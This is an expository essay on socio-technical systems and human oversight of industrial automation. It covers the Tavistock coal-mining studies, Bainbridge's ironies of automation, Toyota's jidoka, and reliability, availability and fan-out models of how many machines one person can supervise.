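# Socio-technical approaches to AI and robotics, and why complex automated systems still depend on human oversight

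## What it means to assess a machine together with the work around it

A socio-technical approach treats a machine, the people who work with it and the organisation of their work as one system, and judges that system by its results. Researchers at the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London developed the approach in British coal mines around 1950 and later took it into textile mills and chemical plants; others applied it to the design of computer systems. Assessing a factory robot this way means considering its success rate, the time people spend keeping it running, the skill this takes, and what happens when nobody is free to help.

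In a hypothetical example, two robots load the same part into the same press. Robot A succeeds in 99% of its cycles, and a line worker can reset it in 1 minute after a failure. Robot B succeeds in 99.5%, but each failure takes a technician 20 minutes to fix. Over 1,000 cycles, A fails 10 times and needs 10 minutes of labour, while B fails 5 times and needs 100 minutes, ten times as much despite its higher success rate.

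The labour is the number of cycles, times the share that fail, times the minutes per failure. At 20 minutes per failure, B would have to succeed in 99.95% of cycles to match A, which means cutting its failures to a tenth. Its maker could instead keep the same success rate and cut the average repair to 2 minutes.

A is not the better purchase in every factory. If each failed cycle also ruins a part, A ruins five more parts than B but saves 90 minutes of labour. B is then cheaper overall if a part costs more than 18 minutes of labour, assuming a technician and a line worker cost the same per minute. A's advantage also depends on its 1-minute reset time, which reflects staffing as much as the robot because it assumes a worker is nearby. If the nearest worker has to walk for nine minutes to each failure, A stands still for 100 minutes in total, as long as B does with a technician beside it.

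### The coal-mining studies

British coal mines had this problem on a large scale after the Second World War. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalled a newly nationalised industry in which productivity failed to keep pace with mechanisation, men were leaving for factory jobs, and absence among those who stayed averaged 20%. Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published a study in 1951 of what mechanisation had done to the work.

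Under the older "hand-got" method, small teams dug coal from short faces and did every task themselves. The mechanised "longwall" method spread the men along one very long face and divided the job among three shifts, so no team saw the whole job. The Talking About Organizations podcast episode *Sociotechnical Systems* summarises the 1951 paper's findings: efficiency rose, but losing the old groups led to low morale, quarrels, blame between workers and resistance to management. Managers could no longer observe the whole operation either, and the mines added layers of supervision.

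Bamforth had also come across an alternative at his old colliery in South Yorkshire, where miners in a new seam had formed groups that exchanged jobs and shifts and largely ran themselves, with few accidents and high output. The regional coal board stopped the research there and, by Trist's account, objected to any mention of it in the 1951 paper. Researchers later measured the two ways of working against each other in County Durham.

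Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall coal faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits in *Alternative Work Organizations*. Both faces used the same cutting technology and required the same jobs: cutting under the coal, clearing and blasting, shovelling it onto a conveyor, then moving the conveyor and roof supports forward for the next cycle. On the "conventional" face, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each assigned one task and paid for it. On the "composite" face, 41 men formed a single group, shared one pay packet equally and rotated among tasks and shifts.

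| Measure | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Output per man per shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential, allowing for haulage | 78% | 95% |
| Face time spent on work outside the production cycle | 32% | 0.5% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the coal-filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |

On the conventional face, 32% of face time was lost to extra work, and 25 percentage points of that were work that one group had made for another. The cutters' pay depended on yards cut, so they did not mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers thought about tons filled, and set roof supports with little regard for the men who would have to move them on the next shift. Since the mine paid for the extra work, nobody had much reason to object.

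Supervisors' work also changed on the composite face. On the conventional face, settling pay involved 170 separate items, and first-line supervisors spent their days bargaining over these and chasing late work. The composite face had seven pay items, and its supervisors had time for safety and for what the face would need next. One of the three shift officials above them was no longer needed, and several supervisors felt at first that their own jobs had vanished.

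A comparison of two coal faces is limited evidence for the effect of work organisation. The coal at the two faces differed in thickness and in how much stone it contained, and the conventional face had worse haulage. The raw gap in output is about 50%, but it falls to about 22% after adjustment, near the 25% that Trist later reported for the Durham work. Trist also described the faces as alike in everything but work organisation, a stronger claim than the original comparison supports. In that comparison, Trist and colleagues claimed to have established the direction of the effect but not its size. On the composite face, 42% of possible earnings depended on the whole team's output, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of that incentive from the effect of rotating jobs.

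A second comparison in the same work partly addresses this objection. Two composite teams worked side by side with the same pay agreement and equipment, but one rotated its men freely while the other kept each man mostly to one job. The rotating team extracted 2 to 3 percentage points more of the available coal, a small but consistent advantage of 20 to 30 tons a week. When conditions worsened and the workload rose, one-day absences doubled in the team with fixed jobs but barely changed in the rotating team. Pay cannot explain that difference. The evidence for an effect on strain looks stronger than the evidence for any large effect on output.

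### Joint optimisation

Trist's colleague Fred Emery turned the lesson into a design principle, joint optimisation, which holds that the technology and the work organisation should be designed together because optimising either one alone can worsen the whole. Abbas and Michael (2023), in *Socio-Technical Theory*, trace the term to an earlier and looser idea of "goodness of fit" between people and equipment. Joint optimisation goes further than this earlier idea, since the best whole may need a machine or a work arrangement that is not the best of its kind.

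Suppose Robot B's maker redesigns the guard and the restart procedure, and the factory trains line workers to clear the simpler faults. If the workers can now deal with four out of five failures in 2 minutes each, and a technician still spends 20 minutes on the fifth, the labour per 1,000 cycles drops from 100 minutes to 28, even though the robot's success rate stays the same. Neither the new guard nor the training would have achieved this reduction alone.

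The principle has had critics from early on. *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978) re-examined the case studies behind it and concluded that the self-managing groups had only limited freedom, which was subordinate to particular economic objectives. That matters for any claim to optimise "jointly", because somebody has to decide how much a ton of coal counts against a day of sickness. Adoption was also poor. The National Coal Board did not dispute the Durham results, but it had pits to close and a wage agreement to protect, and it did not take up the method. Trist attributed similar refusals elsewhere to managers' unwillingness to share power. He may have been right, but as an advocate of the method he was not a neutral judge of why others declined it.

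The Tavistock Institute's *Socio-Technical Systems*, a summary of the institute's work, draws the lesson from the coalfields that new technologies fail when they fracture the social structures that give work meaning. The Durham figures support the narrower claim that a machine can work tolerably well for a long time while the people around it bear a burden that nobody has measured. The conventional face had not failed. Its managers thought of it as a normal, regular producer, and over the years they had come to take its losses for granted.

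### Automation, autonomy and oversight

Around 1960 the Tavistock researchers studied chemical plants and power stations, where machinery already did most of the physical work. Trist described the worker there as standing outside the process, adjusting, interpreting and monitoring, with the main job of keeping a complex system steady. Supervision, which in the mines had meant officials overseeing men, here meant men overseeing machines, and this is the sense that matters for automated production.

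Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do. The degree of automation depends on how much of the sensing, analysis, decision-making and action the machine performs. For example, a camera that flags scratched panels automates the sensing and some of the analysis, but an inspector may still decide which panels to scrap.

Autonomy is the range of situations, and the length of time, in which a machine can act without a person's help. A bottling line may automate nearly every movement and still stop at the first fallen bottle, which makes it highly automated and not very autonomous. A cart that finds its own way around a pallet left in the aisle has more autonomy, although all it does is carry boxes. Robot B is more autonomous than robot A if one counts the cycles between failures, 200 on average against 100, and yet it uses more labour. (The "autonomous groups"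 of the mining studies were groups of people who ran their own work. The word had nothing to do with machines there.)

An exception is a situation that the machine cannot handle within its normal routine. An intervention is one occasion when a person pauses, corrects, resets or advises the machine, or takes over from it. The two counts can differ because one exception may need several interventions, and a person may intervene needlessly.

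In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, the machine acts, and the person monitors it and steps in when needed. Human oversight is a broader term that covers everyone who watches, corrects, authorises or answers for an automated system, including people who never touch its controls. For example, a quality manager who approves a batch for release exercises oversight, even though she could not stop the robot that made it.

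The human work around an automated process falls into seven roles. A robot that welds brackets gives an example of each.

| Role | Example at the welding robot |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and limits | A production manager fixes the hourly output and the range of acceptable weld strength |
| Set-up and programming | A technician teaches the robot the path for a new bracket |
| Monitoring | An operator follows the welding current on a screen |
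| Handling exceptions | A line worker frees a bent bracket and restarts the robot |
| Maintenance and repair | An electrician replaces a worn cable |
| Improving the process | An engineer traces the bent brackets to a worn tool and changes the inspection of incoming parts |
| Answering for the result | A manager takes responsibility for the welds that leave the plant |

In a small workshop, one person often fills several of these roles, but the work in each grows and shrinks for different reasons. Exceptions increase with the number of cycles and decrease as the robot becomes more reliable. Programming depends mostly on how often the product changes, so a perfectly reliable robot that welds a new bracket every week could need more programming than an unreliable one that welds the same bracket for years. Greater reliability does not necessarily reduce the work of answering for the result.

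### How closely people watch

Monitoring takes several forms, which require very different amounts of a worker's time. In continuous watching, a person follows the process the whole time it runs, as a furnace operator watches temperature and flame during a melt. If the two robots in the opening example take 30 seconds per cycle, a worker who watched either one for all 1,000 cycles would spend 500 minutes on it. The difference between 10 and 100 minutes of resetting would then matter much less.

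Supervision by exception frees a person to do other things until a machine signals a fault. A machinist may look after six automatic lathes and go to whichever one has lit its warning lamp. This saves a lot of the machinist's time, but it depends on each lathe detecting its own faults. If a lathe doesn't detect that its tool is chipped, it keeps cutting and the machinist gets no warning.

Periodic inspection catches some faults that a machine does not signal. A technician might measure every fiftieth part from a moulding machine. If a fault begins just after one measurement, the machine can make up to 50 bad parts before the next measurement reveals it, so the right interval depends on the cost of a bad part and how fast faults develop. Factories can combine automatic signals and inspection on one machine, with a lamp to signal jams and a gauge to detect slow drift.

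### A lasting need or a passing stage

The coal studies compared ways of organising men who shovelled coal by hand, before coal faces became fully mechanised. Work organisation made a difference at that level of technology, but the studies leave open whether production will always need people.

One view is that complex systems will always need people, because materials vary, tools wear, products change, and every added layer of automation brings its own faults and set-up work. The best-known statement of this view is a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the tasks that remain with people because designers could not automate them. The opposing view is that human supervision is a temporary stage of development. Engineers learn what to fix next from each exception that a person resolves, and Toyota's principle of jidoka, by which a machine detects an abnormality and stops itself,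 already removes the need for constant watching. On this view, industry is moving towards the "lights-out" factory, which runs for long periods with nobody on the production floor.

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Ten robots that each need 10 minutes of help per shift use 100 minutes of labour. If the factory installs a hundred better robots that need only 2 minutes each, the total rises to 200. Work can also move between roles, as when a plant needs fewer operators to clear jams but more technicians to maintain the sensors that prevent them. A claim that human supervision is temporary therefore needs evidence that labour falls across all roles, not just on the production floor. Those who think it is permanent have to say which role will remain and why a better machine could not take it over. Responsibility for the result, for example, may stay with people because law or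 custom requires it, however good the machine becomes.

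## Theoretical arguments for and against lasting human supervision

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) mainly explained why people do badly at the work automation leaves them. She gave much less space to why they would always have such work, although later writers often cite her for that claim. She wrote about the process industries, where automatic controls keep a plant steady and a control-room operator takes over when something goes wrong.

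### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's argument starts with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants them out of the system. The designer automates whatever he can and leaves the operator the tasks that he "cannot think how to automate". These tasks form an arbitrary collection, since nobody put them together as a job that a person could do well. Designers also make errors, which Bainbridge believed could be a major source of operating problems, although the people who had collected figures on them were reluctant to publish.

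In a control room, the operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, to take over or call a more experienced colleague. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is faulty, and an operator who has long seen the system run well will probably not be checking. Requiring a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

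Even an alert operator may be unable to check the machine. If engineers can specify a decision completely, a computer will make it faster than a person and use more variables, so nobody can confirm in real time that it followed its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. That judgement is of little use if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task.

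Taking over control is harder still. Experienced process operators move a plant to a new setting with few actions, while beginners make the output swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that this skill fades without use, so a good operator who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again. Knowledge of the process also fades, and people gain it by acting and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. An operator also needs to understand the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to build that understanding, but someone answering a sudden alarm cannot do that.

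Operators usually take over when the process is behaving abnormally, so they need more skill than on an ordinary day. If a plant needs one manual take-over every 2 years and five crews share the shifts, each crew faces one every 10 years on average. If engineers halve the number of take-overs, that interval grows to 20 years. This is why Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

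Some steps in this argument rest on observation, while others follow from how the task is set up.

| Step | Kind of claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Designers leave people the tasks they could not automate | Close to a definition of residual tasks | A designer who automates everything, or who chooses the human tasks deliberately |
| People watch quiet processes badly | Empirical | Work that keeps their attention up |
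| An operator cannot check a faster computer's decisions one by one | Logical, if the computer really is faster and weighs more variables | A slower machine, or a check on results that takes little time |
| Unused skill fades | Empirical | Regular practice |
| Reliable machines give operators little practice | Arithmetic | Simulators, or periods of manual control |
| Take-overs are harder than ordinary work | Logical only if the machine keeps the cases that are easy for people | Faults that defeat the machine but not a person |

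In factories, taking over from a machine is often no harder than ordinary work. A worker who stands a fallen bottle upright doesn't need a skill that fades without practice. The machine can't do it because its designers gave it no means of picking up a bottle. The ironies of automation apply most to diagnosing faults and steadying a process, and much less to clearing jams.

These steps also don't show that people will stay involved, because they describe what happens to people under partial automation. A designer who found a way to automate the remaining tasks would avoid all of these effects. Bainbridge gave two other reasons for her claim that people will always be involved. Automating some modes of operation may cost more than the product justifies, and the public may refuse high-risk systems with no human component, though both the costs and public attitudes could change.

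### Why training and procedures only partly help

To keep operators' skills from fading, Bainbridge suggested that they run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or train on a simulator if that seemed unrealistic. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so for extreme situations she wanted training to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults. Written procedures cannot cover unforeseen faults either, and she found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence when the instructions run out.

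Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, extended this criticism to human factors engineering, the discipline that fits equipment and work to people. They argue that it treats variation in how people work as a defect and tries to control it through training, procedures, design and automation. They regard the variation as an asset, because people's actual work always differs from what planners imagine and somebody has to bridge the difference.

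Hollnagel and Dekker argue that training people only in what the job specification requires leaves them helpless when the specification is wrong. Procedures have the same weakness, and they cite evidence that breaking the rules in a non-standard situation can be safer than following them. New equipment can also create work. In a 1996 study of operating rooms, technicians had to connect, label and zero the sensors and then rearrange the display before each operation, so that the team could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Automation also restricts people to the inputs a machine recognises. If someone responds in any other way, the machine may do nothing or enter a state nobody anticipated. Hollnagel and Dekker reject the assumption that a machine can replace a person at one task without changing anything else, because this is possible only where the parts of a system do not interact.

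These examples show only that the standard remedies can go wrong, whereas Hollnagel and Dekker claim that a design inevitably fails to solve the problem it was meant to address. A guard that keeps hands out of a press does solve its problem, and does so reliably. Their main examples come from hospitals and cockpits, where conditions change with each patient or flight, while a factory can spend years making its conditions more uniform. Their criticism does weaken the easy reply to Bainbridge that a little more training would fix the problem.

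### The argument from variety

A more general argument for human presence starts from the number of different situations a system meets. In the 1950s the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety, under which a controller can hold a result steady only if it has enough different responses for the disturbances it faces. In the simplest version, any one response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, so with D kinds of disturbance and R responses there are at least D/R distinct outcomes. A packing machine that faces 12 kinds of disturbance with 4 responses will produce at least 3 different outcomes. It needs at least 12 responses to turn out the same good pack every time.

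In this argument, people supply responses that no designer had to list in advance. A worker can cut away a torn wrapper, turn a box round or telephone the supplier. But the law does not require the responses to come from a person. The factory can build more of them into the machine, buy more uniform boxes so that fewer disturbances arise, or accept a wider range of results. It can also have the machine stop whenever it detects a disturbance. This single response covers all 12 kinds and always has the same outcome, which is that the machine stops making packs. Whoever restarts it then has to deal with the variety of disturbances.

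David Woods, an American researcher on how complex systems cope with surprise, argued in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018) that designers cannot simply keep adding cases, because every system has finite resources and a changing environment, so its plans, procedures and automation can never cover everything that will happen. He used "brittleness" for a rapid collapse of performance when events push a system past its limits. Its opposite, graceful extensibility, is the ability to stretch those limits when a surprise arrives. For example, a packing line that stands idle for a day because a supplier has changed a label is brittle, while one whose technician can adjust the camera in ten minutes has some graceful extensibility.

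There is little evidence for the theory. In *Graceful extensibility in asset management*, Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues (2021) made what they called a first attempt to assess it, using the introduction of the V250, a high-speed train for a line between Amsterdam and Brussels. The trains left service in January 2013, less than six weeks after commercial operation began, when ice caused one to lose a base plate and others had further incidents. The researchers compared Woods's ten propositions with 176 coded items from reports, videos and memos, and most of the predicted patterns matched. But they had picked the case as an example of failed adaptation, and one failure cannot show whether successful projects differ. The case also concerns the organisations that bought, tested and approved a train, so it provides little evidence about how people supervise a machine.

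Even if Woods is right, his argument does not show that people in particular are needed, because a machine that could adapt to surprises would also meet his requirement. A plenary lecture abstract published by the IEEE Control Systems Society, a professional body for control engineers, draws on his work and extends the requirement to all adaptive systems at every scale, including biological ones. People also have limits, and Woods included "agents and roles" alongside automation in his list of things that cannot cover every event.

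The argument from variety gives a reason to expect that exceptions will not fall to zero while materials, products and surroundings keep changing. But it doesn't predict how often exceptions will occur, and a factory's staffing depends on that. If there is one an hour, somebody has to be in the building, whereas if there is one a year, it may be enough to have someone who can be reached by phone.

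### The myth of full autonomy

The historian of technology David Mindell called full autonomy a myth in his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Citing this myth, Dégallier-Rochat, Kurpicz-Briki and colleagues (2022) argued in *Human augmentation, not replacement* that robots and narrow AI, meaning AI for particular problems, will never be completely autonomous because people will always have to define a machine's intentions. They concluded that machines therefore cannot replace people completely.

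The inference holds only for the role of setting goals. At the welding robot described earlier, a production manager sets the hourly output and the acceptable strength of a weld. If a person must always do that, some human work will always remain, but it does not follow that anyone has to watch the robot weld, free a bent bracket or replace a cable. People choose a programme on a dishwasher and then leave the kitchen. Likewise, a manager could set the goals for a thousand robots in the morning, and that alone would not require anyone to stay and supervise them.

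The fact that people set a machine's goals implies a need for lasting supervision only if people cannot state those goals completely in advance. Suppose the manager asks for 200 brackets an hour at a given strength, but a new batch of steel reaches that strength only at 150 an hour. The original instruction does not settle whether output or strength matters more, so someone has to decide. How often this happens depends on how much circumstances vary and how well the machine can work out what the manager would have wanted. Both have to be measured and cannot be inferred from the fact that people set the goals.

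Dégallier-Rochat and colleagues also include such machines in their own scheme. They adapt a table that sorts technologies by who selects the action and who develops the method, and in the category of "automating technologies" the machine does both. They object to this category because it mechanises the worker. That may be a good reason for a company to choose something else, but it does not show that the machine would fail without a supervisor. They also state that the tasks left over from earlier automation are completely beyond current robots and AI. They were judging the machines of 2022, so the claim needs checking against newer ones.

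### Jidoka and the case for full automation

Toyota's engineers concluded that nobody should have to monitor a machine. Toyota (1973), a manual used as course material by Taiichi Ohno, a main architect of the company's production system, and his team, explains why. A machine that cannot stop itself will keep making defective parts and may damage itself. The factory therefore has to assign someone to guard it, and this person adds no value to the product. Toyota reserved the word "autonomation", or jidoka, for machines that stop themselves, to distinguish it from ordinary automation. The two words sound alike in Japanese, but autonomation is written with a character that includes the sign for a person.

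The manual supports this with two examples. In the first, new equipment takes over 90% of one person's job. The factory still needs someone for the remaining 10%, which is often watching the machine, so it has paid for the equipment and saved no wages. In the second, three workers each stand beside one machine while it runs. If one of them loads all three machines in turn, the other two can do something else, but only if the machines can safely run unwatched.

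Toyota traces jidoka to the looms of Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota Group. A device from 1896 stopped his power loom when the weft thread broke, although the editor of the manual's English edition says an American company had patented the idea nearly 20 years earlier. A 1924 model changed its shuttle, the part that carries the thread, as part of its normal operation, without interrupting weaving as earlier shuttle changes had.

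Proponents of full automation can extend this to every interruption. A machine that stops at once makes no further defects and shows engineers where to look for the cause. Once they remove it, that stop does not recur. Toyota urged its suppliers to do this even for failures that occur one time in a thousand. According to the training organisation Gemba Academy, Ohno wanted to start by making it easy for workers to stop the line, because frequent stops make managers and engineers think harder about removing their causes. The next step was to make lines stop without human intervention.

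Drawing on an earlier writer, de Souza, Sousa and colleagues (2025) state in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* that human supervision of an automated system indicates poor maintenance and poor work organisation. On this view, a machine that still needs watching either lacks a stop device or has a fault that nobody has fixed. The paper contrasts this with the now common view that people make automated systems more reliable by stepping in when judgement is needed, and it suggests that jidoka, the practice of designing machines to stop when a fault occurs, suits simple and routine tasks.

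Bainbridge agreed with part of this. She recommended automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive, and she wanted failures of automatic systems to be obvious. The harder cases for her were processes that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, whereas a press can halt in a second and wait an hour for a technician. Much of the apparent conflict between her and Toyota comes from the different machines they had in mind.

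Like all supervision by exception, jidoka depends on the machine detecting its own faults. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She also asked who notices when an alarm is faulty. Engineers can partly solve this problem by designing the circuit so that a broken wire stops the machine, but a sensor stuck at a normal reading will still go unnoticed.

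Toyota says in its current account of its production system that machines, robots and IT cannot evolve any further on their own, and that only humans can carry out kaizen, the continuous improvement of work. It also requires people to do a job thoroughly by hand before engineers build a machine for it. Jidoka relieves people of monitoring, but they still have to deal with exceptions, repairs and improvement.

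Anyone who expects full automation therefore has to go further than Toyota, and the outcome depends on whether a factory can remove causes of failure faster than new products, materials and wear create them. Suppose a plant gains 4 new kinds of fault every month and eliminates half of those it had at the start of the month. The number settles at 8. If the plant eliminates 80% a month, the number settles at 5. Even if it eliminates all of them, the 4 new ones remain, so faster problem-solving alone cannot bring the number to zero.

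Robots that learn could change this. If a robot could handle a torn wrapper the first time it encountered one, torn wrappers would no longer be exceptions. Learning could also spread quickly. If the robot records how a worker clears a jam, its maker can train every robot of that model on the recording, whereas the worker can show only a few colleagues. The maker can store the resulting skill as software, which does not fade if it goes unused for ten years. A robot that discovered a better way to load a press through its own trials would also contradict Toyota's claim that only humans can improve a process. Toyota gives no detailed argument for that claim.

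The same reasoning extends to repair. A human mechanic is not logically necessary, since two robots could repair each other. They would need enough dexterity to replace a gripper or a worn cable, and enough diagnostic skill to know which one to replace. Failures that affect both robots at once, such as a power cut or a bad software update, are harder to handle. A factory could prepare for some of these with backup power and a second, independent control system, but its designers would again have to foresee what could go wrong. Lights-out plants offer a practical test of how far robots can replace human mechanics.

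### Three explanations and what they predict

A person may work beside a machine because the machine cannot do the task, because a person can handle rare cases for less than it would cost to automate them, or because someone must be answerable for the result. All three reasons can apply in the same factory, for different roles.

People still do some work because automating it costs too much, which is easy to mistake for machines being unable to do it. Suppose a fault occurs 200 times a year and takes a worker 6 minutes to clear. That is 20 hours of labour, or $800 at $40 an hour. A device that clears the fault for $3,000 a year is not worth buying, however well it works. Better machines can make the remaining human work even less worth automating, because if the fault occurs only 50 times a year, the labour costs just $200.

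A general-purpose robot could be easier to justify because its cost would be spread over many kinds of fault. A hundred faults like the original one cost $80,000 a year in labour. A robot that could clear all of them for $50,000 would be worth having, although no single fault would justify it. The factory saves money only if it can use the freed hours or employ fewer people, which is the same difficulty Toyota saw when a tenth of a job remained.

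| Reason for the person's presence | Expected change as machines improve | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Human work shrinks task by task as machines master each one, and wages make little difference | People keep doing tasks that affordable machines already do reliably elsewhere |
| Cost | People leave high-volume lines first and stay where faults are rare and varied; staffing follows wages and the price of machines | Staffing hardly responds to a large change in wages or machine prices |
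| Answerability | A responsible person remains however rarely the machine fails; staffing follows law and public opinion | Owners remove the responsible person once the machine improves, with no change in law or public opinion |

A fall in interventions per machine is consistent with every explanation in this table, so it cannot show which one is right. It would be more informative to compare cases where the machine is the same but something else differs, such as wages or the law. If a company runs the same robot in two countries and uses more attendants where wages are lower, cost is probably part of the reason. If it dismisses attendants after a change in the law but keeps running the same robots, it employed those attendants at least partly because someone had to be accountable.

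If people are needed because machines keep encountering new situations they can't handle, as the argument from variety holds, human work should jump when a factory introduces a new product and then decline as engineers deal with the new faults. A robot that learns well should make each jump smaller. If the jumps stay the same size from one generation of robots to the next, the machines are getting better at familiar work but not at handling new situations.

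A person can be answerable for a machine's work without watching it. A manager in another town can take responsibility for a day's welds after inspecting a sample. The job changes if the law or the public demands that the responsible person also be ready to step in. If the machine rarely fails, that person has to stay alert with little to do and take over with little practice. Bainbridge considered such work one of the worst types of job, "very boring but very responsible". At one automated plant she knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual.

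## Formal models of reliability, maintenance and the number of machines one person can supervise

Engineers can measure how often a factory's machines stop and how long each stop takes to clear, then use a few simple formulas to estimate output and staffing needs. The formulas are easy to misuse because each rests on assumptions that a factory may not meet.

### How small failure rates add up

A robot that completes each step of a job correctly 99% of the time will finish a twenty-step job without error about 82% of the time, because 0.99 to the power of 20 is about 0.82. At 99.9% per step, the figure rises to about 98%. Raising the per-step rate from 99% to 99.9% therefore reduces the number of jobs with an error from about 182 in 1,000 to about 20.

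The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, meaning that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another. If all the errors came from warped parts, and a warped part caused an error at every step, the same 1% of jobs would fail each time and 99% would finish without error. At the other extreme, if no job ever had more than one error, each of the twenty steps would spoil a different 1% of the jobs and 80% would finish without error. Assuming independence gives a result close to this lower limit.

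The result can fall below 80% if engineers tested each step on its own, starting from a perfectly placed part. In a real job, a part that sits slightly crooked after step 3 may make step 4 fail more often than it did in the test.

Recovery from errors makes the job more likely to finish. If the robot detects and corrects nine out of ten errors, a step that succeeds 99% of the time becomes as reliable as one that succeeds 99.9% of the time, and the job finishes 98% of the time. Trying again helps less when the cause of the error is still there. If a second attempt succeeds only half the time, the job finishes 90% of the time.

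*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports an improvement of about this size on a real task. Up to 96 robots shared one control program, which was trained on the pooled records of their attempts. Success at a multi-stage phone-packaging task rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. During training, people still judged every attempt and reset the workspace, and this work grows with the number of attempts even if few of them fail.

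### Availability and the speed of repair

For a machine that breaks down and needs repair, the usual measure is availability, the share of time it is able to work:

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair)

A station that runs for 490 minutes between failures and takes 10 minutes to repair has an availability of 98%. If ten such stations form a line with no space for parts between them, a stop at any one stops them all, and the line runs about 82% of the time (0.98 to the tenth power). This assumes that stations fail independently and can break down even while the line is stopped. If they fail only while working, the figure is 83%.

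A buffer, which is a store of parts between two stations, makes the stations less dependent on each other. With 10 minutes' worth of parts in front of it, a station can keep working through an average stop at the station before it. Very large buffers would bring the whole line close to 98%, but the stations would need slightly more repairs per shift because they would spend more time working.

Robots that work side by side need no buffers. In the 96-robot run of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, a fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but faults took up 1.3% of total robot time. If each fault affected one robot, it stopped that robot for about 27 minutes on average. If every fault had stopped the whole fleet for that long, the robots would have worked only about 45% of the time.

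Availability depends only on the ratio of repair time to running time, so halving the repair time raises it as much as doubling the time between failures. Either change raises the availability of the station described above from 98% to 99%, and that of the unbuffered line from 82% to 90%. As with the two press-loading robots, both changes save the same repair labour, and having fewer failures also means fewer spoiled parts, but faster repair may be much cheaper. If 7 of the 10 minutes of repair time are spent waiting for a technician, stationing one next to the line raises the station's availability to 99.4%. To match that without moving the technician, the station would have to run more than three times as long between failures.

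### Fan-out

Researchers on human-robot interaction approached staffing from the operator's side in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, which they called neglect time. They compared this with the effort a person needs to get the robot going again, usually measured as interaction time. The share of a person's attention that one robot takes up is then

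attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

Fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise, is 1 divided by this share:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a machine runs for 60 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of help, it takes up 5/65 of the operator's time, or 7.7%, and the fan-out is 13.

In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) derived the same formula by counting visits. While the first machine runs for 60 minutes, the operator has time for 5-minute visits to twelve others, which makes 13 machines in all. For machines that differ, they checked whether each could be left alone long enough for the operator to attend to all the others. A machine that can be left alone for only 20 minutes could therefore share an operator with at most four machines that need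 5 minutes each.

Olsen and Wood's 2004 paper *Fan-out* divides the time a robot stays active by the interaction time. For a factory robot that stands idle while someone sets it up, this gives 60/5, or 12. The answers of 12 and 13 are compatible because the operator is in charge of 13 machines, 12 of which are running at any moment while the thirteenth gets help.

Neglect time depends on the person and the task as well as the machine. Olsen and Goodrich pointed out that a designer can lengthen it by making the robot slower. Olsen and Wood tried to measure it in advance by placing simulated robots at random spots and timing them until they got stuck, but their figures were consistently too high. People had redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and had given them short, safe goals because they did not trust them with longer ones. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing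 Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025) splits neglect time into what the robot can do alone and how the person distributes attention. In three experiments, this model predicted fan-out more accurately than the older models. The number of robots a person could handle depended on how well the person's distribution of attention matched what the robots could do alone, rather than on the robots' autonomy alone.

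### Machines that wait for the same person

A fan-out of 13 keeps the operator busy every minute without making any machine wait, but only if the machines stop in turn, at exact intervals. In practice, two machines sometimes stop within a minute of each other, and at other times none stops for half an hour. Industrial engineers have studied this since at least the early 1950s as the machine-interference problem, so called because machines that need the same repairer delay one another's repairs. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (2007) reviews the research.

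*Machine-repairmen problem*, a set of lecture notes on production systems, gives the basic model. One repairer looks after c identical machines, whose running and repair times are random and exponentially distributed. This means that a running machine is equally likely to stop in any minute, however long it has already run, and that most repairs are short but a few are long.

Let r be the average running time divided by the average repair time. In the long run, the number of running machines rises from k − 1 to k as often as it falls from k to k − 1. Repairs cause the rises, at the same rate however many machines are waiting, because there is only one repairer. Stops cause the falls, and with k machines running they come k times as fast as with one. The share of time with exactly k machines running, P(k), therefore follows from the share with one fewer:

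P(k) = P(k − 1) × r / k

Since the shares for 0 to c machines must add up to 1, this gives

P(k) = (rᵏ / k!) / (1 + r + r²/2! + … + rᶜ/c!)

The operator is idle only when all c machines are running, so the operator is busy for a share 1 − P(c) of the time. Each machine runs for a share r × (1 − P(c)) / c. With 60 minutes of running and 5 minutes of help, r is 12, and the model gives these results:

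| Machines per operator | Each machine runs | Operator busy | Machines running on average | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 8% | 0.9 | none |
| 6 | 89% | 44% | 5.3 | 3 minutes |
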